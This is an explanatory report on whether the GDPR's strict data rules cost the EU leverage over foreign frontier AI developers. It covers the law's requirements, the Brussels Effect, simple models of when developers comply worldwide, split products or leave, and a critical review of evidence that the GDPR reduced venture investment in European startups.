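# Does strict data regulation cost a jurisdiction influence over frontier AI norms?

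## What does the GDPR require, and what would count as influence over AI developers?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on the use of information about people. The EU adopted it in April 2016, and it became enforceable on 25 May 2018. Economists have studied it more closely than any other strict data law. It therefore offers the best evidence on whether a jurisdiction with strict data rules loses or gains influence over the companies that build the most capable AI models.

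*The European Union general data protection regulation* (Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025; written in 2019) describes the GDPR as an extension of a 1995 directive that few companies obeyed because the fines were trivial. In 2017, the French data protection authority imposed its maximum fine on Facebook, which was €150,000. The GDPR refined the directive's principles and greatly increased the penalties for violating them. The United States instead has privacy laws for particular sectors, such as credit reporting, and only general consumer protection law for much of the rest.

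### What the law requires

The official text of the GDPR, hosted by Poland's data protection authority UODO, defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, including names, location data and online identifiers. Processing includes collecting, storing, consulting and deleting data. Information on health, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation belongs to special categories, which organisations may not process unless an exception applies, for example if the person has explicitly consented or has chosen to make the information public.

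The GDPR requires a firm to have one of six legal grounds before it processes personal data. *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation* (Johnson, 2022), a review of what economists have learned about the law, lists three as relevant to most firms. Consent must be free, informed and affirmative, so a pre-ticked box does not count, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Contract covers the data a firm needs to deliver what the customer ordered, such as an address for shipping a parcel. Legitimate interest, the most flexible ground, lets a firm use data without asking, as long as the person's rights do not outweigh the firm's reasons.

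For AI, legitimate interest matters most, because a developer that collects text from millions of websites cannot ask everyone who appears in it for permission. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the heads of the national data protection authorities, explained how the test applies to AI. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a developer must first name an interest that is lawful, precise and real, and building a chatbot to assist users can qualify. It must then show that it needs the personal data and has no less intrusive way to reach its aim. Finally, the authority weighs the interest against people's rights and considers what those people could reasonably have expected, given where the data came from, what privacy settings the site had, and whether they know the data is online. If their rights outweigh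 the interest, the developer can add safeguards beyond those the law already requires. Authorities decide case by case, so the opinion does not declare any particular model lawful. AI providers often rely on legitimate interest for training although the legality of doing so is in dispute, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German trade report, and a pending amendment would write this use into the GDPR.

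People also have rights against the firm. They can get a copy of their data, correct errors, have data deleted in certain circumstances, and take it to another provider. With some exceptions, they can refuse a decision with serious consequences if a machine alone made it. The firm normally has one month to act on a request. An AI developer that relies on legitimate interest, which is more flexible than consent, also has to handle objections. It has to tell people that they may object for reasons to do with their own situation, and it has to stop using an objector's data unless it can show compelling grounds.

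The GDPR also applies to firms outside the EU. Article 3 covers any firm with an establishment in the EU, wherever its servers are. It also covers firms with no establishment there if they offer goods or services, paid or free, to people in the EU or monitor what those people do there. A free chatbot offered to users in Paris falls under the GDPR even if its maker has no office or server in Europe.

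Firms need a separate justification to send personal data out of the region. The simplest is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission, the EU's executive, finds that another country protects data well enough. Without one, firms can use standard contract clauses that the Commission has approved, or binding rules within a corporate group. The EU's top court struck down two arrangements for transfers to the United States, in 2015 and 2020, because American surveillance practices fell short of EU standards (WilmerHale, *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*, 2025). A third arrangement has operated since 2023 and survived its first court challenge in September 2025. The appeal was still pending in November 2026, when Duball's *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (2026) reported more than 3,700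 participating organisations.

The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of its basic principles, people's rights or the transfer rules. The maximum is half that for lesser failings, such as weak security. The percentage sets the limit for firms with a turnover above €500 million, so a firm with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €4 billion. Authorities can also order a firm to limit or stop its use of data, which may hurt an AI developer more than a fine would during a product launch.

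Most actual fines have been far smaller. Johnson reports that by September 2022 a public tracker listed 1,279 fines, worth €2 billion in total. Most were for €10,000 or less, and the seven largest all went to Amazon, Meta and Google. Each EU country has its own data protection authority, and a multinational deals mainly with the authority in the country where it has its main EU establishment. Johnson notes that this gives firms an incentive to base themselves where they expect a weaker regulator, though other countries' authorities keep considerable rights in such cases.

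### Where AI developers meet the law

The companies at the frontier of general AI include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, all headquartered in California. Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba also build advanced models. Influence over the frontier therefore mostly means influence over foreign companies for the EU.

These companies use personal data at several points. They first train models on large amounts of web text, which includes news about named people, forum posts, and leaked or forgotten personal details. Chatbot users then type in their own information and often other people's. The company may keep those conversations to train later models, which is a separate use of the data and needs its own justification. Users also upload photographs and talk to voice assistants. A photograph is not automatically special-category data under the GDPR, but it becomes so once someone processes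 it by technical means to identify a particular person.

The GDPR may also apply to the model itself. Models can reproduce fragments of their training data, so the EDPB declined to treat every trained model as anonymous. A developer that claims its model is anonymous has to show that the chance of anyone extracting personal data from it, or obtaining such data through ordinary queries, is insignificant. If a developer trained a model unlawfully and the model still contains personal data, the breach can affect whether running it is lawful, and another company should check how the developer made the model before deploying it. If the model is anonymous and running it involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to its operation.

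### Four kinds of influence

Leverage, as used here, is a regulator's ability to make a developer do what it would not otherwise have done. The last clause is the hard part. Suppose that a European authority demands a switch with which users can keep their conversations out of training. If business customers had already persuaded the developer to build one, the authority has gained a compliant firm and exercised no leverage. Where the demand does change something, the change can take four forms, which need different evidence:

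1. Compliance inside the region. The developer adds the switch for accounts in the EU and leaves everybody else's as they were.
2. Worldwide change of practice. The developer gives the switch to all its users, including those whose governments never asked for it.
3. Copying by other lawmakers. A legislature in, say, Brazil passes its own law requiring the switch, and developers then answer to that law as well.
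4. Access before release. The developer shows the authority its plans before launch, and the authority can question them or obtain changes while changes are still cheap.

The GDPR gives regulators a limited route to early access. A firm must assess the impact of high-risk uses of personal data in advance, and must consult the data protection authority if it cannot reduce a high risk. The law has no general licensing system for AI models.

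A developer can also comply with EU rules by keeping a product out of the EU, as some websites did in 2018 when they blocked European visitors. It is hard to say whether this counts as influence, because the rule changes where the firm offers the product but not how it works elsewhere.

The norms fall into two groups. Rights norms concern how a developer treats the people whose data it holds, including whether it informs them, lets them object and deletes their data on request. Safety norms concern what a model can do and who can get hold of it. They include testing for dangerous abilities before release, guarding the model against theft, and reporting serious incidents. The GDPR is a law about rights, though it overlaps slightly with safety because firms must secure personal data and report breaches to the authority, normally within 72 hours. A developer could honour every deletion request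 and still release a model that helps criminals break into hospital networks. The EU's duties on the safety of general-purpose models come from a separate law, the AI Act of 2024. So if a data protection authority gets a developer to improve its objection form, that shows influence over rights norms, and a claim of influence over safety testing needs separate evidence.

### How economists measure the law's effects

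Most studies of the GDPR use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group subject to a law with the change in a group that is not. Suppose that investors made 100 startup deals in the EU and 100 in the United States in the year before the law, and 90 and 110 in the year after. EU deals fell by 10. American deals rose by 10 over the same period, and if Europe would have followed the same path without the law, it would have reached 110. The estimated effect is therefore

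(90 − 100) − (110 − 100) = −20 deals.

The calculation assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the law and that the law did not affect the comparison group. Both assumptions are doubtful for the GDPR. It took effect across the whole EU at once, so researchers can mistake the effect of any other shock to the European economy after May 2018 for an effect of the law. The start date is also debatable, because some firms began preparing in 2016 and others were late.

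Johnson identifies three problems that run through this research. One is spillover into the comparison group. American firms with European customers also have to comply, and some apply the same standards to all their customers. In the example, suppose investors moved five of the 110 American deals out of Europe because of the law. Without the law, there would have been 105 American deals and Europe would have matched that number, so the true loss is 15 deals and the estimate of 20 is too large. If the law instead put investors off five American startups that serve Europeans, there would otherwise have been 115 American deals, and the true loss is 25. The more the EU influences conduct abroad, the less useful American firms are as a comparison group, and the harder it is to measure the law's effect in Europe.

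Uneven enforcement also makes the GDPR's effects hard to interpret. In surveys, most firms admitted they were not compliant at the deadline, and regulators did not fine the online advertising industry until the end of 2020, despite repeatedly criticising it. Effort also varied by country and firm size. A small measured effect may therefore mean that the GDPR is cheap to obey, or that many firms were not obeying it. The studies measure the effects of the law as authorities enforced it, and stricter enforcement might have cost more and changed firms' behaviour more.

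The third problem is that the law reduces the data available for studying its effects. When websites need consent to track visitors, those who refuse are missing from the records. Johnson describes work by Goldberg and colleagues with data from Adobe Analytics, a tool that websites use to count visits and sales. Recorded activity fell by about 12% after the GDPR. Some of that drop may be lost business, and some may be people who used the sites as before but were no longer recorded. The researchers could only put bounds on each share. Studies of company accounts or investment deals mostly avoid this problem, since the GDPR does not restrict such data.

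### Two rival arguments

On one view, strict data rules reduce a jurisdiction's influence. Compliance is expensive and burdens small and young firms most, so investors put less money into domestic startups and fewer of them grow into serious AI developers. A regulator has the most power over companies whose staff and assets are in its territory. A region without leading developers has fewer of these companies, and probably fewer engineers who can tell the regulator what to ask for. Meanwhile, foreign companies delay their products or don't release them in the region. Threatening to ban a product has little effect when its maker has already kept it out of the market, and other governments decline to copy the rules when they see the harm. Proponents of this view can cite the economic literature, which Johnson summarizes as largely, though not universally, documenting harm to firms.

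The opposing view is that the EU's influence comes from its customers. The EU is a large and rich market, and a company that sells there has to follow EU rules wherever its headquarters are, or face fines that grow with its worldwide turnover. Running one version of a product is often cheaper than running two, so the company may apply the European standard everywhere. Other legislatures can then borrow a tested law that firms already know how to comply with. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this spread of EU rules the Brussels Effect, and it depends on conditions that not every product meets. Proponents can also cite Johnson, who reports that foreign firms serving EU consumers can show higher levels of compliance, and that some global firms extended their GDPR measures to customers outside Europe. If they are right, Europe's influence depends much less on the size of its own AI industry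 than on how many Europeans foreign developers want as users.

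## How can a regulator change the conduct of firms based abroad?

EU rules can take hold abroad through the market alone, with no need for international institutions or other nations' cooperation, as Bradford argued in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). This does not happen with every rule. Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, an interview with a law journal, names five conditions, and a jurisdiction needs all of them:

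1. Market size. The jurisdiction has so many well-off consumers that few global firms can afford to stay out.
2. Regulatory capacity. Its institutions have the expertise and the powers to write rules and enforce them.
3. Strict rules. Its politicians are willing to use that capacity to go further than other governments do.
4. Targets that cannot easily move. Consumers stay where they live, so a firm that wants to sell to them has to follow the local rules. Capital can go elsewhere.
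5. Costly splitting. Firms find it easier or cheaper to follow one standard everywhere than to behave differently in each region. Bradford calls this non-divisibility.

To change the conduct of firms based abroad, a regulator needs the will to regulate as well as a large market. The United States has a huge consumer market and capable agencies, but Bradford says that from the early 1990s it was unwilling to regulate, so firms had little reason to follow US standards.

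The condition about splitting explains why firms apply some EU rules worldwide and others only inside the EU. Bradford gives several reasons why a firm might not split. Sometimes splitting is legally impossible, as with a global merger, which two companies cannot complete in one country and call off in another. Sometimes the obstacle is technical, as when engineers have built privacy protection into a product's design. Economies of scale can make two versions too expensive. A firm may also worry about its reputation if it openly protects Europeans better than its other customers.

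Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied these conditions to AI shortly before ChatGPT came out, using the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act. They added that firms are more likely to adopt one standard everywhere when their industry consists of a few multinationals, as frontier AI does. If all the large firms comply worldwide, none of them loses customers to a less careful rival.

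### Which practices can a developer confine to Europe?

Frontier AI meets most of the other conditions reasonably well. Siegmann and Anderljung put the EU's share of the world AI market at 15% or more. The EU is stricter than the United States on personal data. China has gone further than the EU on some matters, such as recommendation algorithms, but the EU only needs to be stricter on some points for its rules to have an effect abroad.

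Regulatory capacity is harder to judge. The draft AI Act would have required the training data of high-risk systems to be "free of errors and complete", a standard no large dataset meets. Microsoft, Google, Facebook and DeepMind objected, and in early 2022 the French presidency of the EU Council, where the member states' governments meet, proposed softer wording. A rule that nobody can follow gives firms a reason to leave or to ignore it. Enforcement matters too, because a firm that can ignore a rule inside the EU is unlikely to adopt it elsewhere.

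A regulator has more influence over a foreign firm when the firm's customers cannot easily leave the jurisdiction. A chatbot user in Lyon stays in Lyon when the rules tighten, but a French founder who finds European data rules too heavy can set up in San Francisco. So the EU can have a strong hold over the service that OpenAI offers to Europeans but little influence over where new AI companies start. Business customers are somewhere in between, since a multinational bank could move some of its AI work to its New York office.

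A developer's ability to confine a rule to Europe depends largely on how early in development it has to comply. Siegmann and Anderljung use the term "early forking" for a change to a fundamental part of a system early in its development. To offer both a compliant and a non-compliant version, the developer then has to maintain two systems in parallel. Training a frontier model is the clearest case. The developer trains one model at great expense on a huge amount of text and serves it everywhere. If a European authority ruled that certain web pages may not be used in that training, the developer would have no cheap way to remove them from the finished model for European users only. It could train a second model for Europe, leave the pages out for everyone, or stop offering the model in Europe.

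Features and settings are much easier to split by country. A developer usually knows a user's country, so it can show a privacy switch or an objection form only to Europeans. This takes some extra code and a second set of help pages. Siegmann and Anderljung expected rules that require surface changes, such as a notice that the user is talking to a machine, to have only a very weak worldwide effect unless customers elsewhere came to see the notice as a sign of quality.

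Developers can separate some training data by region, but not all of it. Conversations come in through accounts, so a developer can leave out those of European users and train on everyone else's. Web text isn't labeled this way. An American forum may contain a post about a Belgian nurse, and no developer can reliably pick out the posts about Europeans from billions of pages. A ban on training with conversations would therefore probably change things only for Europeans, whereas a ban on scraped personal data would affect the model that everybody uses. After the main training, a developer can make some adjustments for one region without building a new model, such as adding a filter that blocks answers about a named person.

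A company that already runs separate versions of a product for different markets can add another difference at little cost. This is one reason Siegmann and Anderljung expected less effect on Chinese companies. ByteDance, for example, offers TikTok outside China and supposedly keeps its business and technology separate from its Chinese operations. A firm may also create separate versions, despite the expense, if applying a rule everywhere would do it too much damage. If the EU made Google publish its full search algorithm, website owners could use it to push their pages up the rankings, so Google might use a different algorithm elsewhere.

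### Complying everywhere, splitting or leaving

Siegmann and Anderljung describe a firm's choice as a decision tree. When a region introduces a stricter rule, the firm decides whether to stay in that market. If it stays, it either applies the rule worldwide or offers a separate version of its product for the region.

Suppose a developer earns a profit of 80 elsewhere and 20 in the region. Complying costs 3. Applying the rule worldwide costs 5 more, while making a separate regional version costs 2 more. Worldwide compliance yields 80 + 20 − 3 − 5 = 92, a separate version yields 80 + 20 − 3 − 2 = 95, and leaving the region yields 80. The developer therefore makes a separate version, and only people in the region get the privacy switch. The table shows what happens if the rule concerns training, which raises the extra cost of a separate version to 8, and if the regional profit also falls to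 6.

| Regional profit | Cost of a separate version | Worldwide compliance | Separate version | Leaving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 92 | 95 | 80 | Split |
| 20 | 8 | 92 | 89 | 80 | Comply worldwide |
| 6 | 8 | 78 | 75 | 80 | Leave |

The last row shows the case in which a shrinking market reduces the regulator's leverage. When splitting costs 8, the developer stays as long as it earns more than 8 in the region, which is the cost of complying plus the cost of extending the rule worldwide. It would stay if its regional profit fell from 20 to 9, but leave if that profit then fell to 7. Developers differ in their costs and earnings, so the loss would be more gradual across the industry, and the firms that earn least in the region would tend to leave first.

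The EU's leverage over foreign developers depends on the profit they earn from European customers. A data law that put European AI startups out of business would lower that profit indirectly if the startups had been buying access to foreign models, or if Europeans became poorer and spent less on AI. It could also raise that profit, because the foreign developers would face less competition. Evidence that the GDPR harmed European startups is therefore not enough to show that the EU lost leverage over OpenAI or Google.

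The region's relative size also matters because the cost of extending a rule grows with the number of customers elsewhere, while the cost of a second version hardly does. Suppose that the developer's profit outside the region doubles to 160, that extending the rule now costs 10, and that a separate version still costs 8. The developer would earn 167 by complying worldwide and 169 by offering separate versions, so it chooses separate versions, even though the region is as profitable as before. Fast growth in America and Asia could thus end the worldwide effect of European rules without weakening compliance in Europe.

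Customers elsewhere may also prefer the stricter product. If the privacy switch in the first row attracts customers worth 4 outside the region, complying worldwide yields 96, more than splitting does. Without the rule, the developer still would not have added the switch, because it would have had to spend 8 to gain 4.

Real costs are hard to estimate. Siegmann and Anderljung report that the Commission expected its draft AI Act to add 6–10% to the cost of developing high-risk systems, while a study it had commissioned estimated up to 17%. Neither estimate was for frontier models, which the draft did not class as high-risk.

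The example also assumes that a developer cares only about profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its filing for a stock market listing, describes a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Such a company might accept a lower profit to comply with a rule it agrees with. Current profit is also a poor guide to OpenAI's decisions. The company took in $13.07 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). It is presumably staying in Europe for the money it expects to earn later, so "regional profit" has to include expected future profit.

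### Why fines on worldwide turnover matter

A developer can also stay and ignore the rule. Doing so costs it the fine, multiplied by the chance of receiving one.

Suppose a developer has annual worldwide revenue of 100, of which 5 comes from the region, and would have to spend 3 on compliance. If the law set the maximum fine at 4% of regional revenue, the fine would be at most 0.2, and the developer would rather pay that every year than comply. The GDPR applies the 4% to worldwide revenue, so the maximum is 4, or 80% of the developer's annual revenue from the region. Complying would then be cheaper if the developer were sure to be fined the maximum.

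A maximum fine of 4% of worldwide revenue equals 20% of a company's regional revenue if the region supplies a fifth of its total. If the region supplies less than 4%, the fine is larger than a full year's revenue there. Fines on worldwide revenue therefore add most to a regulator's power over companies that are big globally but do little business in its region. For OpenAI, the maximum fine would be about $520 million based on its 2025 revenue, and the company would owe it whether or not it made a profit.

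The threat of a fine is weaker in practice because authorities rarely impose anything close to the maximum. If compliance costs 3 and the maximum fine is 4, ignoring the rule is cheaper unless the chance of a maximum fine is above 75%. A heavy fine also doesn't keep a developer in the region. It makes compliance more attractive than defiance, but a company that leaves can avoid both the cost of complying and the risk of future fines. An order to stop using the data has a similar limit, since it threatens only the business the company still wants to do in Europe.

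### How much is Europe worth to frontier developers?

About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a summary of its listing documents on the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网. The EU's share was smaller, because that third also includes Britain, Canada, Japan, India and other countries. If the EU accounted for half of it, or about 17% of total revenue, the maximum GDPR fine would equal roughly a quarter of Anthropic's yearly EU revenue.

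Even a modest share of Anthropic's revenue is now a lot of money. *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, puts the company's worldwide revenue at $16.956 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up from $4.731 billion in the first. If a third still came from abroad, foreign customers were spending more than $5.6 billion a quarter. The European market is probably growing quickly in absolute value, but its relative share could be rising or falling.

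Revenue by region is only a rough guide to a regulator's leverage. 东方财富网 reports that about 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales came through distribution partners such as Amazon and Google, and a partner may resell to customers in other countries. Amazon and Google also have large European businesses to protect, which may give the EU a second way to put pressure on Anthropic. Euronews' *Anthropic IPO filing warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity'* (2026) notes that the company relies heavily on two customers. If one of them left or moved its account to another region, the regional shares could change considerably.

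Subscriptions brought in less than 20% of Anthropic's revenue, which suggests that most of it comes from businesses. European businesses have their own duties under the GDPR and may ask Anthropic for a product they can use lawfully. ChatGPT's revenue probably understates what OpenAI would lose by leaving Europe, because many people use it without paying and some of them may pay later.

OpenAI and Anthropic are expanding in Europe, which suggests that they plan to stay. OpenAI is adding 200 jobs in Dublin, which will bring its roles in Ireland to 450, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI to create 200 jobs in Dublin* (2026). Anthropic describes its new Milan office as its sixth in Europe. This expansion does not guarantee that every product will reach Europeans on time.

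### Which predictions from 2022 can now be checked?

Siegmann and Anderljung expected most multinational firms to stay in the EU market because of its size, and that looks right so far for OpenAI and Anthropic. They also thought the United States was unlikely to pass stricter AI laws than the EU, which was true at least through 2025. Mok reported that year, in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, that President Trump had revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety on his first day back in office and that the United States had no binding federal AI law.

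Less has come of their hopes for cooperation. They thought the EU might spread its approach through international bodies and joint work with Washington, since the EU and the US together accounted for more than half of the world's AI spending. Mok finds little American interest in this. The US plan of July 2025 treats AI diplomacy mainly as a way to export American technology to allies, and criticises international bodies for promoting burdensome rules.

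The most important prediction here is Siegmann and Anderljung's view that a worldwide effect was likely for some general-purpose models, depending on whether the AI Act would cover them, whether compliance would require early forking, and how large the market for high-risk uses became. The final Act did include duties for general-purpose models. Outsiders can partly check whether those duties lead to early forking. If a developer offers the same model in Paris and Chicago, it has not forked. But it may have ignored the European rule or already met it, so someone also has to find out whether the rule changed the model. Anyone can also compare a chatbot's notices and privacy settings in the two cities to see which rules the developer follows only in Europe.

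### Does a jurisdiction need its own frontier developers?

Mok thinks the Brussels Effect is weaker for AI than it was for earlier online services. One reason is that many governments want AI companies of their own. He describes countries that want models trained on their languages and cultures, AI startups worth over a billion dollars, and control over where their data goes. Another reason is that the United States and China now compete through subsidies and export controls, which Europe finds hard to match because it lacks a single industrial policy. He still thinks the size of the European market matters for AI, as it did before.

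One argument for having European developers is that Europeans could use their models if foreign firms left. Banning a foreign product that broke the rules would then do less harm to users, so the regulator's threat to ban it would be much more believable. But a good European model would also take customers away from the foreign developers, giving them less reason to stay. The substitute also doesn't have to be European. If OpenAI withdrew and Google stayed, most users could switch to Google's models. The argument is strong only if the foreign developers leave together, for instance because their own government orders them to.

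Expertise is a better reason why having frontier labs nearby could help a regulator, because it can hire their former staff. Siegmann and Anderljung count expertise as part of regulatory capacity, because well-crafted rules cost less to follow. The EU could get some of it without a leading lab of its own by recruiting from universities, or from foreign companies' European offices if those offices do technical work. It is unclear how far this would make up for not having such a lab.

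Having AI developers on its own territory also gives a government something to bargain with. If the United States and China discussed limits on frontier AI, each could promise to restrain its own companies, while the EU could mainly offer or refuse access to its market. A developer in California might also use a powerful model only internally. The EU would then have no European sales to block, but American authorities could still regulate the company directly.

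For products that Europeans do use, access to customers seems to give the EU enough leverage over foreign firms. The largest digital companies were not European when the GDPR came in, but some extended its protections to users elsewhere. Siegmann and Anderljung give another example, the EU's code of conduct on hate speech, which Google and Facebook applied worldwide. Bradford adds that the EU's competition cases against technology companies mostly benefited other American firms, so the EU did not need European rivals to act.

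A strong home industry might even weaken the rules. Siegmann and Anderljung expected other countries to copy EU AI rules most readily where no large domestic AI companies would oppose them. Large domestic companies could also oppose strict rules within the EU. Mok reports that people in industry and government, especially in France and Germany, already complain that the AI Act is too burdensome for startups and smaller companies. A European company the size of OpenAI would probably make that complaint more forcefully, and politicians would have more jobs and tax revenue to lose by ignoring it.

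## Did the GDPR reduce investment in European startups?

Most young technology companies spend more than they earn and cover the difference with venture capital, money from investors who take a share of the company and hope it becomes far more valuable. Europe was short of venture capital before the GDPR, so its gap with the United States is not by itself evidence that the law did harm. *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) puts venture investment in 2016 at about €6.5 billion in the EU and €39.4 billion in the United States. *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment*, a research summary from the American economics institute NBER, puts the average over the past decade at 0.2% of GDP in the EU and 0.7% in the United States.

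Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman measured the law's effect in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2021), and think tanks still quote their estimate. They combined two commercial databases of startup funding, Crunchbase and VentureXpert, and counted monthly deals from January 2014 to April 2019. A deal is one round of funding, of any size, for one company. After May 2018, the monthly number of deals in EU startups fell by 26.1% relative to the United States, according to *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary by the paper's publisher, INFORMS.

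The result was similar when they compared the EU with the rest of the world, mainly Australia, Canada, China, Israel, India, Japan, Russia and South Korea. The effect was much smaller after the EU adopted the law in 2016 than after the law began to apply in 2018.

Deals fell most among the companies one would expect a data law to affect. They fell by about 31% for startups that depend heavily on data, 34% for early-stage funding and 30.3% for companies up to three years old. Startups selling to consumers, whose decline had already begun in 2016, lost more than those selling to businesses. First-round deals fell less, by 17.8%, according to *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment*, a later summary by Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021). One group, European startups working on privacy and data security, got 50% more deals a month, as AdExchanger's *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments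 Diminished in the Wake of GDPR* reported, but they were too few to make up for the losses elsewhere.

The explanation includes uncertainty as well as compliance costs. Many startups build on services from Google, Apple or Facebook, and these companies announced their compliance plans only around the deadline. Until then, a startup could not know which data it would still receive or who would be liable for it. Investors also had to guess how strictly each country's authority would enforce the law.

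### Why other figures circulate

ITIF's *GDPR Reduced EU VC Investment in Technology 26 Percent* (2025), a note from an American think tank, describes the fall in the number of deals as a fall in investment, which most readers will take to mean money. The number of deals and the amount invested can fall by very different percentages because a few huge rounds dominate the total invested. In data for 2017 and 2018, the average EU deal was about $22 million and the median was $1.42 million.

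AdExchanger, an advertising trade publication, reported that investment had dropped by 36%. It did not say whether this meant the number of deals or the amount of money, and the figure appears in neither the paper's abstract nor the publisher's summary. According to the same article, total funding in the EU stayed flat while funding for American and other companies rose 50% from 2017 to 2018. If so, European startups as a group received about as much money as before but missed a boom elsewhere.

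*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018), the first draft of the published study, reported 17.6% fewer deals a week and 39.6% less money in an average deal. Its data ran from July 2017 to September 2018, so they covered only about four months under the new law. The draft also estimated that young startups might lose between 3,604 and 29,819 jobs, a range too wide to be of much use. The published estimate of 26.1% is the better one to quote, as long as it is described as a fall in the number of deals relative to the United States.

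### Who stopped investing?

Investors tend to prefer nearby companies because they are easier to check on. A new law in a foreign country should strengthen this preference. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, using 97,717 deals from 2014 to 2019, about two-thirds of them in American startups. They counted the deals and added up the money invested in each EU country and US state every month, and adjusted for unemployment, prices, interest rates and GDP per person.

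The paper sorts deals by where the investors were based, particularly the lead investor, who usually puts in the most money and does most of the checking before the deal. The table shows how funding for EU startups changed after May 2018, relative to funding for American ones. The last two rows include percentages calculated from the paper's regression coefficients where its text does not give them.

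| Deals in EU startups | Number of deals | Total amount |
|---|---|---|
| Led by a US investor | −20.63% | −13.15% |
| Led by an EU investor | −12.98% | −4.50% |
| EU investors only | −8.79% | −5.73% |
| US investors only | −19.27% | −15.21% |

American investors clearly pulled back more than European ones, but European investors probably became more cautious too. The paper's introduction describes the falls for EU investors, 12.98% and 4.50%, as not statistically significant. They are significant at the 10% level, though not at the usual 5%, and the 8.79% fall in deals with only EU investors is significant at 5%. The paper estimates that deals with American participation lost more than $1.58 billion in investment a year, but that figure comes from a result that is significant only at 10%.

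Two of the economists, Wagman and Jia, disclose support from an organisation called Data Catalyst. Wagman also disclosed support from the organisation for the 2018 draft. This is no reason to dismiss the results, but most of the evidence on European venture funding comes from this one team and the same two databases, so a replication by other researchers would be very useful.

European investors may have stayed because they could better predict how their local authority would behave. Jia and colleagues also suggest that these investors had fewer good alternatives than investors in California. The distance between EU startups and their lead investors shrank by about 14% relative to the United States. An earlier draft, *GDPR and the Localness of Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2019), found the effect especially strong when investors were reinvesting in a company. The 2025 version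 found it weaker in such cases, which makes more sense if the problem was uncertainty, since these investors already knew the company.

After the GDPR, more American investors joined deals led by a European investor, presumably because a local partner could judge the legal risk. The number of these deals rose by about 10%, with no significant change in the money invested. The paper's introduction puts the rise in the probability of a joint EU-US deal at about 37%, but the main text puts it at 37 percentage points. The second figure is hard to believe, because joint deals made up only 36% of EU deals over the whole period, so their share would have had to roughly double. The regression coefficient suggests a smaller rise than either, from about 36% to 44% of deals.

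The results on deal size are also hard to reconcile. In their 2021 summary, Jia and colleagues reported that the amount per deal fell by 41.89% for foreign investors and 28.08% for domestic ones. But if US investors led 20.63% fewer deals in 2018 and 2019 while the total amount fell by only 13.15%, their average deal must have grown by about 9%. Both findings could be true if most deals shrank and a few very large ones kept the total from falling further. Even so, the evidence that there were fewer deals is much stronger than the evidence that deals got smaller.

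### Did the money move to the United States?

After May 2018, American investors made more deals at home and fewer in Europe. If some of the money they invested at home would otherwise have gone to Europe, the estimate of 26.1% is too high.

It is possible to work out roughly how much too high. Suppose that there were 100 deals in the EU and 200 in the United States, which is about the ratio in the 2025 data, and that 19 deals moved from the EU to the United States. The EU would then have 81 deals, a fall of 19%, and the United States 219, a rise of 9.5%. Relative to the United States, EU deals would have fallen by

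1 − 0.81 / 1.095 = 26%.

Even if every missing European deal had moved to America, Europe would still have lost about 19% of its deals. Assuming the law did not harm American startups, the true loss would be between 19% and 26%.

The GDPR may have harmed some American startups. Kircher and Förderer (2021), in *Does EU-Consumer Privacy Harm Financing of US-App-Startups?*, compared American app startups affected by the GDPR with unaffected ones. The affected startups raised less venture capital and were more likely to close. Johnson, who reviewed the study, describes both effects as small. They would bias the 26.1% estimate in the opposite direction from the shift of money, so the estimate could also be too low.

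This finding also matters for the argument about home industries, because it suggests that startups outside Europe lost funding too. But a startup in Texas can give up its European users and still have a large home market.

### Was it the GDPR?

Events other than the GDPR may also have affected European investment between 2016 and 2019. Britain voted to leave the EU two months after the GDPR's adoption and was still negotiating its departure in 2018 and 2019. The study's EU group includes Britain because the GDPR still applied there, so investors' worries about Brexit could explain some of the measured fall. The United States also cut its corporate tax rate at the start of 2018, which may have made American companies more attractive.

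The GDPR probably played a part anyway. Venture funding in the EU and the United States followed similar trends before April 2016, and the gap opened around the time the law became enforceable. In the 2025 study, deals led by American investors also fell more for data-related startups, where the law mattered more, than for other startups (about 25% compared with about 15%). Brexit or a tax cut would not obviously have affected data-related startups more than others.

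This difference allows a stricter test. Suppose Brexit, taxes and similar factors caused the whole 15% fall among the other startups and hit data-related startups equally hard. The GDPR would then account for a fall of about 12% among data-related startups (1 − 0.75 / 0.85). This estimate is probably too low, because the GDPR also applies to the other startups and must have caused some of their 15% fall.

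Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) used this kind of design in a revised version of the same paper. They compared industries that depend more and less on data, in Europe and the United States, before and after the law. In the more data-dependent European industries, funding rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2% relative to the others. Established American investors also became less likely to lead deals or invest alone. The revised abstract no longer mentions a rise in joint deals. These results are the most convincing evidence so far that the GDPR itself drove American investors away, but the 19.2% covers only one type of deal and does not replace the 26.1% figure for European startups in general.

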